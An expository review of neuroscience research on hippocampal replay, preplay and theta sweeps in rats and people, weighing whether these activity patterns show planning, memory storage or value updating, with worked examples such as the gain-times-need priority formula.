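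Another method shuffles the place fields. The researchers shift each cell's field along the track by a random distance, wrapping it around to the start if it runs off the end, and decode the event again. If the five fields lie at 20, 60, 100, 140 and 180 centimetres on a two-metre track, for example, moving B's field by 30 centimetres and C's by 190 puts both at 90. The fields no longer cover the track evenly, and a field that straddles the end splits in two. The shuffled events may then trace poorer paths than the real one for reasons unrelated to the order of firing.

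Shuffling the decoded time windows has a different flaw. One cell's spikes often spread over neighbouring windows, so the decoded position tends to stay the same for a moment. Shuffling the windows makes the position jump around, so the real event looks orderly by comparison even if the cells fired in a random order.

Each shuffle therefore sets a different null hypothesis, or assumption about what the data would look like without a real sequence. If the shuffle also destroys other structure, such as runs of spikes from one cell, too many events pass as significant. Takigawa and colleagues tried eight common methods at the usual 5% threshold and estimated false-positive rates ranging from 2% to 18%.

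### The dispute over whether preplay exists

In 2015, David Foster's laboratory challenged preplay with recordings from hundreds of place cells at once, made as rats explored three new tracks. Many synchronous events occurred in the sleep before the first run, but the order in which cells fired during them matched the later tracks no better than shuffled data did. This result fits neither reason Dragoi and Tonegawa had suggested for why earlier studies missed preplay, that they recorded too few cells or compared cells only in pairs. Preplay also did not appear when the laboratory cut its data down to 15 cells, about as many as Dragoi and Tonegawa had per mouse. The median correlation strength was then 0.35 in the real events and 0.36 in the shuffled ones.

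After the rats had run on the tracks, their events did trace trajectories. On some days, after the first track, the experimenters gave the rats a drug that blocks NMDA receptors, which many forms of learning require. The place cells still signalled the rats' position on the next two tracks, though less accurately. However, no events formed that traced those tracks. The laboratory concluded that the hippocampus learns the sequences during the experience.

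Takigawa and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. Nobody can independently check what a sleeping rat's hippocampus represents, so they looked for a second sign that a replay event belonged to a particular track. Their rats ran on two new tracks, and many cells fired more on one than on the other. If the order of firing in an event matches one track, then which cells fired and how many times, regardless of order, should also fit that track better.

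Replay events during and after the runs favoured the matching track, but apparent preplay events before the runs did not favour it at all. Once Takigawa and colleagues had adjusted each method to give 5% false positives per track, about 10% of the events before the runs matched one of the two tracks, which is the rate expected by chance.

The published reviews of Takigawa and colleagues contain strong objections to part of this work. All the reviewers doubted that shuffling cell identities reveals the true false-positive rate. One pointed out that each shuffle lets different false events through, so a stricter threshold does not remove the cause. But the reviewers saw value in comparing the order of firing with the track the spikes favour, especially for the period before the runs. They wanted a later study to include cells with a field on only one track, which this comparison left out.

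A test can also miss real sequences. *Challenges in Replay Detection by TDLM in Post-Encoding Resting State* describes inserting known patterns into recordings of human brain activity. A standard detection method missed even strong patterns unless they occurred at implausible speeds. Individual place cells cannot be identified in those recordings, so the result does not explain the negative results in rats, but it is a reason not to treat a failure to find preplay as proof that none exists.

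Grosmark and Buzsáki (2016), in *Diversity in neural firing dynamics supports both rigid and learned hippocampal sequences*, take a middle position. They found that the sequences on a new track combine two groups of cells. Most of the cells in one group fire fast, are not very selective for place, and change little between sleep and exploration. Cells in the other group fire slowly and become selective for place as the rat explores. If this is right, some of the order may exist before the rat explores the track, even though the rat learns most of what the cells convey about the place.

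### Dragoi's reply and the detour experiment

Dragoi's group has continued to report preplay. Zhou, Sibille and Dragoi (2025), in *Generative emergence of non-local representations in the hippocampus*, argue that some negative studies missed it because they averaged the timing between pairs of cells over a whole sleep. Two cells may fire in one order on one track and in the opposite order on another, so the averages reveal little about either track. In their own data, these averages did not match any particular run even in the sleep after it, when replay certainly occurs. This is a good reply to studies that used averages, but it does not apply to the work of Foster's laboratory or Takigawa and colleagues, who examined events one at a time.

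The new experiment used a square maze with sides 150 centimetres long. Five rats ran around it and then slept. The experimenters then replaced the middle third of one side with a U-shaped detour that the rats had never encountered, and later did the same on another side. Theta sweeps along the detour appeared on the first lap, before waking replay of it. Zhou and colleagues suspected that the hippocampus had assembled these sweeps partly from sequences it already had.

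To test this, they picked out the events from the earlier sleep that matched the detour. They calculated how often each cell fired directly after each other cell in these events, and used these frequencies to score the firing in each theta cycle on the first two laps. The real sequence scored higher than 95% of random ones in 14.34% of the cycles, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Events from the same sleep that did not match the detour gave no significant result.

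The result shows that some activity in the earlier sleep was compatible with the later sweeps. Zhou and colleagues say plainly that this is not a prediction in the strict sense, because they could pick out the relevant sleep events only after the rats had run the detour and revealed the place cells' order there.

The rats had no way of knowing that a detour was coming, and preplay of it was no more common shortly before they encountered it than five or six hours earlier. When the team built the same scores from replay after the detour, those scores fitted the theta cycles better than the preplay scores did. Their fit also improved over the laps, while the fit of the preplay scores stayed the same. A stock of existing sequences that experience adds to would produce both results.

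Preplay of unseen tracks therefore remains in doubt. The larger recordings and the two-track comparison are evidence against a strong effect, but they do not rule out a weak one.

### Coming first and foreseeing

Even if this kind of preplay is real, it would not show that the animal foresaw anything. An experimenter could let a mouse sleep and then toss a coin to choose between two tracks it has never seen. If the sleep events matched the chosen track better than chance, the mouse's anticipation of the coin toss could not be the reason. Dragoi and Tonegawa's mice were in much the same position, since they had no information about the track.

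A better explanation is that the connections between the cells already favoured certain firing orders. These connections affect the order in which the cells tend to fire during sleep and which cells come to represent neighbouring places on a new track, so the cells fire in a similar order on the track. *The content of hippocampal “replay”* describes this reasoning as the background to Dragoi and Tonegawa's experiments.

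*Intrinsic dynamics of randomly clustered networks generate place fields and preplay* shows in a simulation that preplay can arise without a built-in map of any track. The simulated cells were randomly connected in clusters. With only minimal input from landmarks, the network produced realistic place fields, and its earlier spontaneous activity contained preplay of them, though nothing in the network computed where a path would lead. Preplay was best when the clusters were fairly distinct but overlapped enough that only a few connections separated any two cells.

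A match is even less surprising if the hippocampus holds many sequences. According to the Japanese research institute RIKEN, Dragoi and Tonegawa estimated that it could hold sequences for at least 15 future spatial experiences. If an animal runs on one new track, researchers will find the sequences that match it, but they cannot recognise the sequences for the other 14 experiences. The match looks like foresight only because researchers used the later run to choose which sequences to look for.

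Researchers noticed this problem early. *Ripples Make Waves*, written soon after preplay was discovered, judges it far more plausible that the hippocampus primes groups of cells for new information than that the animal makes forward plans. *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future* is more sympathetic to foresight, and suggests that preplay may point to an animal parallel to human imagination. But imagining a particular place requires some information about it.

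Activity can also match later activity because it helps cause it. Rice University's *In the brain at rest, neurons rehearse future experience* describes an experiment in which changes in cells' activity during sleep matched their activity when the animals returned to a place they had already visited. The researchers' explanation is that the animals learned something during sleep and the second visit confirmed it, although the headline suggests rehearsal.

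Preplay of an unseen track meets the "covers untried paths" standard, but it doesn't show that the animal used a model of the track, because a mouse that knows nothing about a track has no model of it.

### An arm the rats could see but not enter

Preplay could still be evidence of planning if the animal had some information about the path and a reason to take it. In *Hippocampal place cells construct reward related sequences through unexplored space*, Ólafsdóttir, Barry and colleagues (2015) created nearly these conditions. Four rats ran 20 laps on the stem of a T-shaped track. A barrier of wooden bars kept them out of the two arms but let them see in. An experimenter then put food at the end of one arm and stood beside it to attract the rats' interest.

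The rats then rested for at least an hour in an enclosure beside the track. The experimenters removed the barrier only after this rest and let the rats run on both arms, which revealed the order of the place cells on each. Of 1,628 events during the rest, 7.37% matched the baited arm, compared with 4.86% expected by chance. For the other arm, 4.41% matched, close to its chance level of 4.22%. In an earlier rest, before the rats had seen the maze, matches were not significantly above chance for either arm.

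The effect is small, since the 7.37% amounts to 120 events and about 79 would be expected by chance. A Bayesian decoder, which used all the spikes, gave much the same result in the three rats with enough cells. Events in the earlier rest did not match the stem the rats were about to run on, so the experiment also failed to reproduce preplay of an unseen track.

Ólafsdóttir and colleagues originally titled their paper "The Hippocampus Constructs Desired Paths through Unexplored Space", according to its published peer reviews. The reviewers thought "desired paths" might claim too much. They expected more forward events than reverse ones if the sequences represented a route to the food, but the two were about equally common, at 6.93% and 7.80%. They also worried about the size of the effect and about one rat that supplied only nine matching events. The team changed the title and stopped describing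 the sequences as plans for a desired path.

The reverse events are compatible with planning, since a planner can work backwards from a goal. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues suggest that forward preplay might simulate a run to the food and reverse preplay might evaluate that run. A bias towards forward events would have been evidence for planning, but they found none.

Ólafsdóttir and colleagues leave open whether the hippocampus simulated runs along the arm or whether a ready-made group of cells simply became linked to the arm because it mattered to the rats. Both could be true, because an animal could plan with ready-made sequences if it attached them to a place before going there. A sequence cannot be attached to an unseen track until the animal gets there, but a rat that can see an arm could attach a sequence to it in advance and then use the sequence to represent a run it has not made. The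 bias towards the baited arm is some evidence that this happened, since it appeared only after the rats had seen the food.

This preplay does not show that the rats used the sequences to choose an arm. The food lay in plain view at the end of a single arm, so the rats had almost no route to work out. Each rat also had only one free choice, the first turn after the barrier was removed, and all four turned towards the baited arm. Because the choices did not vary, nobody could test whether preplay predicted them.

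A more demanding experiment could place food where two passages meet and visibly block one of them, the left for some rats and the right for others. The rats would be able to see both passages but would never have entered them. If preplay favoured the open passage, attraction to the food would not explain it, because the food would be in the same place for every rat. The experimenters would have to check that the rats had looked at both passages equally, and later let them run through both to identify the sequences.

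Preplay of the open passage would be evidence of planning if it also came before the rat's first move and was weaker in rats that then went the wrong way. In one respect it would be better evidence than prospective replay in a familiar maze, because the rat could not be remembering the route. The sequence could have existed before the rat saw the maze, as long as the rat had linked it to the open passage before choosing.

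## Theta sweeps at choice points

Replay and preplay occur mostly while an animal rests, eats or sleeps. A rat at a junction is usually moving or pausing only briefly, and its hippocampus tends to stay in the theta rhythm. If the hippocampus helps the rat compare the two arms at that moment, theta sweeps are the obvious place to look for evidence.

### How sweeps differ from replay

A sweep lasts about as long as a short replay event, so researchers tell the two apart mainly by brain state and the animal's behaviour.

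| | Theta sweep | Replay |
|---|---|---|
| Brain state | Theta rhythm | Mostly sharp-wave ripples |
| Behaviour | Moving, or pausing at a choice point | Still or asleep |
| Duration | Within one cycle of about 125 milliseconds | Typically 100 to 300 milliseconds |
| Timing | Can recur in cycle after cycle | Separate events at irregular intervals |
| Reach | About 25 centimetres on average in an open arena | 40 centimetres to 2 metres in Pfeiffer and Foster's arena |

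The figures for reach come from different experiments, and Pfeiffer and Foster left out short replay events. But Yu, Ji and colleagues compared theta sweeps and replay in recordings from a single maze and also found that replay reached farther (*Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation*, 2026).

### Phase precession

Sweeps are closely related to phase precession, which John O'Keefe and Michael Recce described in 1993. When a rat enters a place cell's field, the cell fires late in the theta cycle. As the rat runs through the field, the cell fires earlier in each new cycle.

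Suppose a theta cycle lasts 125 milliseconds and a place cell fires a burst every 110 milliseconds while the rat is in its field. Each burst comes 15 milliseconds earlier in the cycle than the one before. If the first burst comes 110 milliseconds into a cycle, the eighth comes only 5 milliseconds into its cycle. A rat running at 40 centimetres a second covers about 31 centimetres between those two bursts, which is the length of the field.

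Suppose three such cells, A, B and C, have overlapping fields along a track. The rat is just leaving A's field, is halfway through B's and has just entered C's. In this cycle, A fires at about 5 milliseconds, B at about 58 and C at 110. A's field is centred about 15 centimetres behind the rat, B's at the rat and C's about 15 centimetres ahead. In about a tenth of a second, the cells therefore trace a path that takes the rat three quarters of a second to run. The next cycle produces a similar sequence from slightly farther along the track.

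Cells that fire in a slightly faster rhythm than theta can produce a forward sequence without any goal or decision, so a forward sweep on a straight track is not evidence of planning. The case for planning depends on where sweeps go when the rat has more than one option.

### Evidence for deliberation

In 2007 Adam Johnson and David Redish reported recordings from the hippocampal region CA3 of rats on mazes with T-shaped junctions. The rats sometimes paused at a junction and looked one way and then the other, which psychologists call vicarious trial and error. During these pauses, the position decoded from neural activity ran ahead of the rat, first down one arm and then down the other. Similar sequences occurred when rats recovered from a wrong turn. The recordings showed strong theta and no sharp-wave ripples, so these sequences were not ordinary replay.

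Andrew Wikenheiser and Redish (2015) found that sweeps also vary with the rat's destination. Their rats ran around a circular track with several feeding sites and could stop at the next one or run on to one farther away. Sweeps reached farther ahead when a rat was heading to a distant site than to a near one, and their length predicted where the rat would stop. This links sweeps to a goal, but the rat may have already chosen that goal before the sweeps occurred.

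Kenneth Kay and colleagues (2020) then found that as rats approached a junction, their place cells could switch regularly between the two arms, representing one in one theta cycle and the other in the next, about eight times a second. This could happen without the rats stopping to look around.

Together, these experiments are reasonable evidence that rats consider both arms before they turn. However, Nakano, Barry and Clopath (2026) point out in *Decoding Medial Entorhinal Cortical Dynamics Produces Planning‐Like Alternations in Hippocampal theta Sequences* that the sweeps Kay and colleagues recorded did not predict which arm the rat would choose. The rats could still have been comparing the arms, because an animal that considers two options equally will represent both equally, whichever it then chooses. But the result leaves little evidence that the sweeps were related to the choice.

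### Alternation without a choice

Vollan, Gardner and colleagues (2025), in *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space*, found the same alternation in rats searching for crumbs in an open arena, where there were no arms to choose between. They recorded from 16 rats, with 384 to 1,522 cells per session in the entorhinal cortex, which contains grid cells, and the neighbouring parasubiculum.

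Sweeps pointed about 24 degrees to one side of the rat's head and then about 24 degrees to the other. Among groups of three successive sweeps, 79.8% alternated this way, compared with 61.1% when the team shuffled the directions. Place cells in the hippocampus produced matching sweeps about 20 milliseconds later, which suggests that the hippocampus may receive them from the entorhinal cortex.

The sweeps did not depend on where the rat could go. On elevated tracks, they extended over the edges into places the rats had never visited. In the arena, they passed through high, opaque walls. They alternated in darkness and in REM sleep, when theta returns.

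An ordinary decoder cannot detect sweeps into unvisited places, because it has firing rates only for places where the rat has been. Vollan and colleagues solved this partly by using grid cells, whose fields keep the same positions relative to each other across environments. They could measure these relationships in an open arena and then use them to decode positions beyond the edge of a track.

They also simulated an agent that moved in a straight line and aimed each sweep to overlap as little as possible with the areas that earlier sweeps had covered. The agent soon began to alternate between directions about 33 degrees to either side. When the team moved it along the rats' paths and gave it the rats' earlier sweeps, it alternated in step with the rats in 68.8% of cycles, compared with 50% expected by chance. Alternating sweeps could therefore be an efficient way to sample the surroundings,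 whether or not the animal has a decision to make.

Sweeps that alternate between left and right offer a simpler explanation for the sweeps seen down both arms of a T-maze. Nakano and colleagues tested this in a simulation with straight, 40-centimetre sweeps directed 20 degrees to the left and right of the rat's heading, regardless of the maze's shape. If the rat is 30 centimetres short of the junction, a leftward sweep ends about 8 centimetres beyond the middle of the crossbar and 14 centimetres to the left. The rat has never been there, so the decoder returns a nearby place the rat has visited, on the left arm. The next sweep appears to go down the right arm for the same reason. The rat therefore seems to be considering both arms, although the simulation includes no options or goal.

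Nakano and colleagues then analysed Vollan and colleagues' recordings from one rat in an M-shaped maze. Place cells for the two arms fired alternately as the rat approached the junction, and entorhinal cells tuned to the matching directions fired roughly 35 milliseconds before them. But similar alternation occurred when the rat was returning to the central arm, where the correct turn was always the same, and even at corners with only one way to go.

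These results come from a single, well-trained rat, and entorhinal cells firing first does not prove that they drive the hippocampus. Nakano and colleagues also cite an experiment by Alison Comrie and colleagues in which theta activity represented distant places and changed with the task's rules and rewards, a finding that straight sweeps to the left and right cannot easily explain.

Johnson and Redish's result may also have a simpler explanation, that the sweeps followed the rat's head movements. Vollan and colleagues found that sweeps are normally centred on the direction of the head. If a rat looks down the left arm and then the right, its sweeps should go down the arms in that order even if it is not evaluating either. The head movements may be part of deliberation, but then the sweeps add less evidence of it than they seem to.

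### Sweeps towards a moving target

*Adaptive modulation of theta sweeps in the brain's navigation circuit*, published in *Science* by the Moser laboratory in August 2026, showed that sweeps can be flexible. According to Norwegian SciTech News' *The Brain's Searchlight* (2026), the researchers tied food to a fishing rod and moved it unpredictably around an arena while a rat chased it. The sweeps became faster and narrower, and pointed at the food instead of alternating widely around the rat's head direction. When the rat lost track of the food and found it again, the sweeps turned towards it before the head did.

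This could mean that the rat was attending to the food or that its brain was preparing to turn. To distinguish the two, the researchers looked for rare moments when the food swung behind the rat and the rat had to turn its head in the opposite direction to the food's movement. The sweeps followed the food, and in some cases they pointed at it while the rat sat still. Ordinary head-direction cells continued to signal where the head was facing.

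A second experiment did not use moving food. Rats entered a dead-end tunnel to get a reward and had to back out because the tunnel was too narrow to turn around in. Just before a rat began to reverse, the direction signal that steers the sweeps rotated by 180 degrees, towards the exit behind the rat.

The chase is good evidence for something like attention, since the sweeps followed the food when the animal moved in a different direction. The researchers call the effect "attention-like". In *New findings begin to resolve theta sweep debate* (Mesa, 2026), Edvard Moser says that full attention also requires the animal to ignore other things, which these experiments did not establish.

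The tunnel experiment provides some evidence that sweeps reflect intention. *Attention-like regulation of theta sweeps in the brain's spatial navigation circuit* (Vollan, 2026) describes sweeps during backward walking as extending in the intended direction of movement. But the exit lay in the same direction, so the rat may have been attending to the exit.

Neither experiment tested planning, because neither required the rat to work out the consequences of different actions. In one, the rat could just follow the food, and in the other, the tunnel had only one way out. Vollan also reports that sweeps can adapt in these ways without prior spatial learning. This suggests a flexible system for directing sweeps that an animal could use whether or not it is planning.

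### Sweeps towards a remembered goal

Yu and colleagues provide better evidence for planning, because their rats could not see the goal. They used recordings from five rats in a maze of 61 hexagonal platforms that experimenters could raise and lower separately. A rat waited on one platform for about 10 seconds until two neighbouring platforms rose, and then stepped onto one of them. It had to reach an unmarked goal through a series of these choices, and often could not move straight towards it.

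The sweeps tended to point towards the goal whichever way the rat was moving or facing. In four rats that learned a new goal, the sweeps pointed towards it more than towards the old one. Yu and colleagues also analysed Pfeiffer and Foster's recordings from the open arena and found that sweeps pointed towards Home more strongly when the rats were returning there than when they were searching for milk elsewhere.

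When a rat moved away from the goal, these sweeps ran backwards relative to its movement. Phase precession also reversed, with cells tending to fire later in each successive cycle instead of earlier. The direction of the sweep therefore seems to determine when each cell fires, so phase precession may result from sweeps instead of causing them.

Yu and colleagues compared sweeps in the last five seconds before correct choices (24,200 sweeps) and incorrect choices (7,938 sweeps). A choice was correct if the rat picked the platform nearer the goal. Rats made more mistakes when they were far from the goal, so the team matched the trials for distance. The sweeps were still more concentrated around the goal direction before correct choices (one-sided p = 0.014 across the five rats).

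Yu and colleagues conclude that sweeps are a neural basis for planning during navigation. The result makes it harder to treat all sweeps as fixed scanning. But the sweeps in this analysis occurred before the rat knew which two platforms would rise, so the rat could not have been using them to compare those platforms. They also pointed straight at the goal instead of following a route the rat could take, and their direction did not predict its next movement. They seem to give the rat a sense of where the goal is, which would help it choose once the platforms rose. A lapse in attention or memory could also have weakened the sweeps and, separately, caused the rat's mistake.

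*Goal-directed hippocampal theta sweeps during memory-guided navigation* reports that sweeps predicted rats' paths to remembered goals in an open environment. Rats there can usually run straight to the goal, so a sweep that points towards the goal also tends to match the path. Alternating sweeps continued during this task, mixed with goal-directed ones. The goal-directed sweeps were coordinated with prefrontal activity and were more likely to reappear in replay. Yu and colleagues similarly suggest that replay may link several sweeps into a longer path, but Joshi, Comrie and Bray (2026) found no change in the content of replay after disrupting activity during running.

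Mesa reports that researchers are starting to agree that sweeps sample the surroundings by default and turn towards a target when the animal has one. Redish, who was not involved in the three 2026 studies of targeted sweeps, calls the goal-directed kind "some sort of planning" signal, while Moser suggests that sweeps could support planning over short distances. The recordings are good evidence that sweeps switch between these two modes, but a sweep towards a goal the rat has already chosen is different from a comparison between two options.

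### When scanning becomes comparison

A robot in a T-maze could have a scanner that sweeps left in one cycle and right in the next, whatever the robot is doing. At eight cycles a second, the scanner would sweep each arm four times during a one-second pause at the junction. The robot could then choose which way to turn at random.

An experimenter could decode both arms from the scanner before each turn, and the scanner would cover arms that the robot had never entered. The robot would therefore meet three of the six standards for evidence of planning without comparing anything. It would fail the other three, because its sweeps would not change with the goal or predict its turns, and changing them would not affect where it went.

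The robot's scanning would be part of a real comparison, even on a fixed schedule, if the robot estimated how good the outcome of each sweep would be and turned towards the better one. Similarly, a pedestrian may look left and right out of habit before crossing a road and still use what they see to decide when to cross. So regular alternation in rats does not rule out deliberation, but it is not evidence for it.

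Nakano and colleagues propose using an F-shaped maze, in which both arms branch off the same side of the central one, to test whether the sweeps follow the rat's options or just its left and right. If place cells for the two arms still alternate from cycle to cycle, fixed left–right scanning cannot easily explain it. If they stop alternating and the rats also make worse choices, the rats may have been using the alternation in the T-maze even though a fixed rhythm produced it.

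The rat must also evaluate what each sweep represents, but a sweep may end well short of the food. The average sweep in an open arena covers only about 25 centimetres, while the food in a maze may be more than a metre away. A sweep into the entrance of an arm could retrieve a cached value for that arm, and the rat could compare two such values without working out where either arm leads. To test for planning, experimenters could devalue one arm's food while the rat is outside the maze, then record from brain regions that respond to reward. If these regions responded less to sweeps into that arm before the rat had entered it again, a cached value would not explain the change.

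Finally, the evaluation must affect the choice. *A bihemispheric circuit mechanism underlies alternating theta sweeps in parahippocampal networks* reports that inactivating the entorhinal cortex and parasubiculum in one hemisphere biases sweeps towards the opposite side. This might let experimenters give one arm more sweeps than the other, but it would also disturb much else. A rat might turn to the favoured side simply because the inactivation affected its movement or attention, so experimenters would also have to check that extra sweeps into an arm with poor food made the rat less likely to choose it.

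## Does replay plan, store memories or update values?

While awake, rats sometimes replay the path they are about to take, but they also replay paths they have just run, maze arms they have not entered for a while and places that no longer hold food. Researchers have proposed three main accounts of what this replay does.

### Three accounts of waking replay

In the planning account, the hippocampus replays possible paths for the coming decision, another part of the brain evaluates them, and the animal chooses one. A rat may reject a replayed path if the evaluation shows that it is a bad one, but replaying a path during a pause should make the rat either more or less likely to take it next.

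In the memory account, replay keeps memories from fading or becoming confused with one another. It should favour places that matter because the animal has often found food there, and places it has not visited lately. The account predicts no particular link between replay and the animal's next choice. *Human hippocampal replay during rest prioritizes weakly learned information and predicts memory performance* (Schapiro, McDevitt and colleagues, 2018) found a similar preference in people who studied 15 objects, took a memory test and then rested in a brain scanner. During the rest, activity patterns recurred more often for the objects they had remembered less well.

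In the value account, replay updates cached values. A rat that finds food at the end of a maze arm can replay the arm and raise the stored values of the turns that led there. This would affect its next choice only if it changed the value of an action the rat was about to consider. *Post-learning replay of hippocampal-striatal activity is biased by reward-prediction signals* provides some support for this account. Roscow, Howe and colleagues trained rats on a maze task that separated the reward a rat received from the difference between that reward and what it expected. Signals related to this difference influenced what the rats replayed after learning.

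Replay could do all three. Nalluru and colleagues, for instance, propose that the hippocampus generates sequences both to explore possible futures and to train the brain's own circuits. Researchers disagree mainly about whether the content of replay just before a choice affects that choice.

### Eight arms and a goal that moved

In many earlier experiments, rats repeatedly ran to the same few places, so a replay of the path to food could have reflected either the last run or the next one. *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan for subsequent choice* (Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues, 2021) describes a task designed to distinguish between the two.

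Their maze had a central box with eight arms. On each trial, a rat drank a little milk at a home port in the box, and then one of two central ports lit up at random. The rat had to hold its nose in that port for 2 to 20 seconds to get another small drink. All eight arms then lit up and the rat could visit one. Only the goal arm provided milk, three times as much as the ports in the box. Once the rat had collected 4 to 15 rewards there, the goal moved to another arm without warning and the rat had to search for it.

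The enforced pauses gave the rat time to plan, and the random choice of central port kept it from relying on a fixed sequence of movements. On many search trials, the arm the rat had just visited, the arm it was about to visit and the previous goal were three different arms, so Gillespie and colleagues could tell which of them a replay depicted.

They recorded from four rats after about three weeks of training. Between 35% and 47% of each rat's ripples were remote, meaning that they mainly represented a part of the maze where the rat was not. Most of the analysis covered the remote ripples that occurred in the box before the choice. By chance, each of the eight arms should account for 12.5% of these.

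| Arm | Share of remote events on these search trials |
|---|---|
| About to be visited | Slightly above chance in two of the four rats |
| Just visited | Well below chance |
| Previous goal | About 20%, clearly above chance in all four rats |
| Each of the other five | About chance |

The pattern hardly changed once the rat had found the new goal and was returning to it reliably. This comparison matters because a searching rat does not know where the food is and so may have little to plan. During the reliable returns, the previous goal was still the most over-represented arm. The arm the rat was about to visit showed only a small effect that varied between rats, even though it now held the food. Replay of the current goal became consistently more common only after about five rewards there, which suggests that it depended more on accumulated reward than on the rat's intention.

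Gillespie and colleagues then tested whether replay was related to rats' choices from trial to trial. They reasoned that if replay guides choices, rats should replay the arm they are about to choose less often before mistakes than before correct choices. Two rats showed no difference, and the other two showed the opposite, replaying that arm more often before mistakes.

Gillespie and colleagues count the extra replay of the upcoming arm before mistakes as evidence against planning, but it is ambiguous, because it would also be expected if replay had drawn the rat to the wrong arm. Two other results make that explanation unlikely. The rats replayed remote places of every kind more often before mistakes, and a statistical model that used the number of replays of each type of arm could barely distinguish mistakes from correct choices. With hundreds of trials per rat, the analysis should have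 detected a strong effect.

Replay and behaviour differed most clearly for the old goal. Within a few trials of the goal moving, the rats visited the old goal no more than any other arm, but they kept replaying it more than other arms for at least two more full rounds of searching and returning. Replaying the old goal did not make them more or less likely to visit it.

The rats also replayed unrewarded arms more if they had not entered them for more than five trials. The memory account predicts both this and the replay of old goals. Gillespie and colleagues conclude that replay strengthens memories of places, and that a separate process, perhaps involving theta sweeps, later uses those memories to plan.

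Loren Frank, the project's senior scientist, had expected the opposite result, according to the Simons Foundation's *Hippocampal Replay* (2021). His laboratory had produced the 2013 experiment by Singer and colleagues, which linked replay to correct choices.

### Replay of the less preferred arm

In 2019 Alyssa Carey, Youki Tanaka and Matthijs van der Meer had already reported replay that ran against the rats' preferences. Their T-maze had food in the left arm and water in the right. The experimenters switched between restricting the rats' food and restricting their water from one session to the next. Hungry rats turned left more often and thirsty rats turned right more often, but their replay shifted in the opposite direction. The researchers found this opposite shift after 13 of 15 switches when they compared replay in the rest period before each session with replay in the rest period before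 the previous session.

This experiment resembles outcome devaluation, because thirst makes food less attractive without any change to the maze. The rats adapted their choices, but they had experienced both states several times and could have learned separate cached values for hunger and thirst.

The simplest planning account predicts more replay of the arm the rat prefers, so the result is evidence against it. Gillespie and colleagues argue that the result fits the memory account, since the less preferred arm had often held a reward and the rat had not visited it lately. This explanation fits the pauses during a session but not the rest period before it. The bias was already present then, even though the arm the rat would go on to neglect was the one it had favoured in the previous session.

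The value account fits these results a little better. When a rat has just become thirsty, its stored value for the food arm is too high, and replaying that arm could help correct it. But replaying the water arm to raise its value would be just as useful, and the bias towards the less preferred arm continued after a session in which the rat made the right choices. Carey and colleagues suggested that hunger and thirst influence replay directly.

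The experiment involved four rats and 19 sessions. The shift was clear across all events but not statistically significant among forward sequences alone (p = 0.10), which are the most relevant to planning a run.

### Replies from the planning side

One reply is that these rats were too well trained to need planning. They may plan while learning a task and then rely on something simpler. Tong and colleagues' results fit this idea, since replay matched the next choice only while rats were changing their preference. But Shin and colleagues found the reverse, since their rats began to favor replaying the upcoming path only as they learned the task. Gillespie and colleagues also cite an experiment by Igata and colleagues in which rats replayed an efficient new route well before they used it reliably. Replay may well have helped those rats learn the route, but it did not predict their next run.

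Another reply is that rats plan by ruling options out, so a rat might replay the old goal to remind itself to go elsewhere. Wu and colleagues found in 2017 that rats replayed the path to a place where they had been shocked and then avoided that place. In the eight-arm maze, though, rats avoided the old goal just as well on trials when they had not replayed it.

*Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning* (2023) tested the same idea in a maze with safe arms and arms where rats received shocks. Most replay occurred at the main reward site between trials, with no bias towards either kind of arm. Only two of the four rats replayed anything just before entering an arm. One replayed a shock arm twice and then chose the safe one. The other twice replayed a shock arm followed by the safe arm, which looks very much like deliberation, but the rat had no choice of arm on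 those trials. These events are too few to support a general claim that rats use replay to rule out options.

Replay might also supply several options for a rat to choose among, in which case no single replay would predict its choice. But on many trials in the eight-arm maze, the rats chose an arm they had not replayed. To choose this way, the brain would also have to ignore the more frequent replays of irrelevant arms, and Gillespie and colleagues know of no evidence that it can sort replays like this.

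A better defence is that the tasks differ. Brad Pfeiffer told the Simons Foundation that replay might serve both memory and planning, with the balance depending on the rat's task. György Buzsáki, whose work helped start the debate, added that a small change to an experiment can change hippocampal activity enormously.

The eight-arm maze requires very little planning. Each arm is a single corridor, so a rat only has to remember which arm is the goal, and a cached value would be enough for that. In Widloski and Foster's barrier maze, the rat had to find its way through a new layout. Finding no link between replay and choice in the eight-arm maze is therefore good evidence that replay does not guide every memory-based choice, but weak evidence about choices that require a new route.

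Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, found that replay served both planning and memory preservation in people performing a single task. Before a choice, participants replayed possible future paths more when planning was more beneficial. After seeing the outcome, with no decision imminent, they replayed paths they had visited less in the recent past. This makes it plausible that replay supports planning at some times and memory at others, though it does not show that rats do the same.

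This defence can fit almost any result, because its supporters can judge whether a task required planning by whether replay predicted choice. To avoid this circularity, researchers would have to specify in advance which trials require planning and then show that the same animal's replay changes accordingly.

Pfeiffer and Foster's results also test the memory account. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that rats replayed paths to Home because they had received many rewards there. This could explain the bias towards Home, but not why replay matched the rat's path when the rat went somewhere else. Pfeiffer thinks the rats were following the replay on those trials, although he accepts that the recordings cannot show this. Frank suggested that the replay may have reactivated an older goal and perhaps biased the rat towards it. If so, replay would influence the next choice, even if no planning was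 involved.

### Gain and need

Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw turned the value account into a precise theory in 2018. They worked out which memory an ideal agent should replay at each moment to collect the most reward in future. Each replayed step updates the cached value of one action in one place, and its priority is

Priority = gain × need

Gain is how much more reward the agent can expect on each visit to that place because of the update:

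Gain = Σₐ Q_new(a) × (π_new(a) − π_old(a))

Here Q_new(a) is the value of action a after the update, and π_old(a) and π_new(a) are the probabilities that the agent takes that action before and after it. The sum runs over all the actions available there. Need is the expected number of future visits to the place, with later visits counting for less:

Need = Σᵢ γⁱ × P(i)

P(i) is the probability that the agent will be at the place after i steps, and γ is a number below 1 that gives less weight to later steps. Mattar and Daw set γ to 0.9 in their simulations.

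Suppose an agent at a junction values left at 0.4 and right at 0.5, and takes the higher-valued action 80% of the time. It then replays a path that leads left to food, which raises the value of left to 1.0. The probability of going left rises from 20% to 80%, and that of going right falls from 80% to 20%. The gain is 1.0 × (0.8 − 0.2) + 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.8), or 0.3.

If the agent will reach the junction in two steps and return every five steps after that, need is 0.9² + 0.9⁷ + 0.9¹² and so on, or about 2, so the replay's priority is 0.6. If the agent will visit the junction only once, 22 steps from now, need is about 0.1 and the priority is only 0.03. A replay with a gain of just 0.05 at a junction the agent will visit as often as in the first case would have a priority of 0.1, so it should happen first.

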